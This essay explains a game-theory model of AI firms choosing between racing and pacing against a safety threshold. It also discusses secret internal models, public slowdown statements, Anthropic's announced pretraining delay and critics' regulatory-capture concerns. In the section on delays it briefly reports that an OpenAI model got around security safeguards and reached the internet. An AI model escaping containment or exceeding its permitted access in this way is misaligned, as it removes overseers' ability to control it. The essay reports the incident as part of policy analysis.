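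In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, dated September 2026, firms can also slow down or restart after a pause, choosing any speed from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI systems, advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is a risk of disaster only when the leading firm's technology is above the threshold. The risk may grow with the distance between them, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

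Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they are slightly beyond the threshold, they pause, but if they are too far beyond it, they race, because waiting would do them more harm than good. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses when to slow down to let it catch up.

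The outcome depends on what the paper calls the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, changing risk. In one of the paper's examples, if one unit of time is a decade, a firm at full speed raises its own profits at 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 per cent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year.

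| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

When both firms race, their profits grow at 10 per cent a year, the difference between the two effects. Pacing halves this growth, so each firm loses 5 percentage points, and pacing is worthwhile only if racing is more dangerous than that. A firm that slows down alone loses 10 points, half of the 20 per cent it gains from its own work. If the danger is greater still, a leader will slow down even alone, because it can remove the risk for a while by holding the most advanced system at the threshold.

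The paper's example has an effective hazard of 9 per cent. Each firm gets 4.00 times its current annual profit if both pace from the threshold and 3.45 times if both race. If one firm is a year's work ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens, pacing until the rival catches up and then racing gives it 3.40 times, so it prefers to race at once. Two firms can be stuck in this race even though they know all the payoffs and would rather both pace.

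Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is a constant 9 per cent whenever firms are beyond the threshold, racing is the only equilibrium when safety advances at less than 10 per cent of full speed, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it advances at more than 55 per cent.

The starting point also matters. With the same constant hazard and safety at half of full speed, two firms that are level with each other would pause for at most about 15 months to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer than that, they would keep racing.

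Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer the race, so their racing is not a coordination failure. But the only harm from a disaster that the model includes is the firms' own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to pace.

### What hidden models do to restraint

AI companies have internal models that the public has not seen. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, and that it earns money and creates risk only once the company deploys it.

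In the middle range, each firm keeps pacing because it expects its rival to race if it breaks away first. The lag delays that punishment. When safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead of half a year's work, which a rival with the same top speed can never close. The next table shows the longest lag at which the firms can still pace, using the earlier example with a constant hazard.

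| Annual rate of disaster | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working in each company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. This would work only if rivals learned how capable the hidden models were. An evaluator who checked safety procedures but kept capabilities confidential would not shorten the lag. Racing can remain an equilibrium even with no secrets, so evaluators make pacing possible but don't guarantee it.

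### What public calls can change

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* lists the three steps of his plan: independent reviewers inside companies, common safety standards among democratic countries, and eventually global agreements.

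Such statements aren't binding, but they could still matter when racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer the pacing equilibrium, and a public endorsement gives each some reason to expect the other to pace. Aumann's objection to cheap talk is weaker here than in a game where each firm chooses only once, because rivals can see a broken promise and respond. When trust is in the middle range, agreeing on a date to start pacing would also help, since neither firm would have to go first.

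Statements alone can't get two firms to slow down when the danger is low enough that both prefer to race. They also do little to build trust, because a company that would never stop can endorse the same plan as one that would.

Public warnings might also change how dangerous companies think the technology is. Neither model includes this effect, because both assume that firms already know the risk. In the example above, raising companies' estimate of the danger from 4 to 6 per cent a year would make pacing possible, if they did not dismiss the warnings as exaggerated.

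### From statements to delays

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay at Anthropic that Amodei described as voluntary. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to at least January to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

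The delay is stronger evidence than a statement, but much weaker than a stop in *Racing to Ruin*, which is permanent and eventually seen by the rival. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the work now on hold. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since the company had told investors about a delay of over a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research has continued, which will make up some of the lost time. A company that never meant to stop might copy such a delay if it would lose little of its lead, but outsiders cannot measure that loss. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent that day, but index funds had to buy them at the same time, so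 the rise is weak evidence of how much the delay hurt the company.

It is too early to tell how rivals have responded. Later on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but this was another statement. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile commentary. Because of the deployment lag, the time between training a model and releasing it, these releases reveal little about how fast Google was working after the September statements. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, about when its next pretraining run should have begun, and those releases likewise reflected earlier decisions.

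Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A legal limit on speed could work even where both firms prefer to race, because it would change what each gains by racing. It would also reduce the lead a company could build in secret. President Trump had already rejected calls for a slowdown in September, for fear of losing ground to China.

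Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a slowdown in the United States alone is not enough, because making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies slowed to half speed and Chinese companies did not, that lead would last one to two years. That may be enough time if safety research is close to catching up, but not if making the risk very small takes many years, as Lifland argues.

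Amodei also argues that building AI is unlike rolling dice with fixed odds, because developers' choices affect the odds of disaster. In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can choose only their own speed, and safety advances at a fixed rate. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If this speeds up safety research as well as slowing the company's other work, the model understates what one developer can do alone.

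### Whom restraint would protect

Some critics think the companies calling for restraint want to protect themselves from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei's plan gives regulators great power without explaining who would control them. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

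In their model, firms have no reason to hold back from a safe technology, because progress by both raises the profits of both. Real competition could work differently. Suppose a firm's own progress raised its profits at 20 per cent a year but its rival's progress lowered them at 25 per cent. The profits of two firms racing side by side would then shrink by 5 per cent a year, and both would gain from an agreement to slow down even if the technology were safe. Development also costs nothing in the model, but real companies could save a great deal of money by slowing down. Companies' support for mutual restraint is therefore weak evidence that the technology is dangerous.

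Other critics complain that Anthropic holds back too little. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company's race towards superintelligence, meant to set a good example, leads others to race too.

Whether restraint protects the leaders depends on who has to slow down. Under the pacing strategy, the leading firm slows and loses its advantage as the other catches up, whereas a limit that slowed every company equally would preserve that advantage. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a similar law would let a trailing company keep working at full speed until it caught up. But Amodei also proposes mandatory testing and audits, which could burden small companies more than large ones. Both models have exactly two firms and no newcomers, so they can't be used to test Le Pogam's claim.
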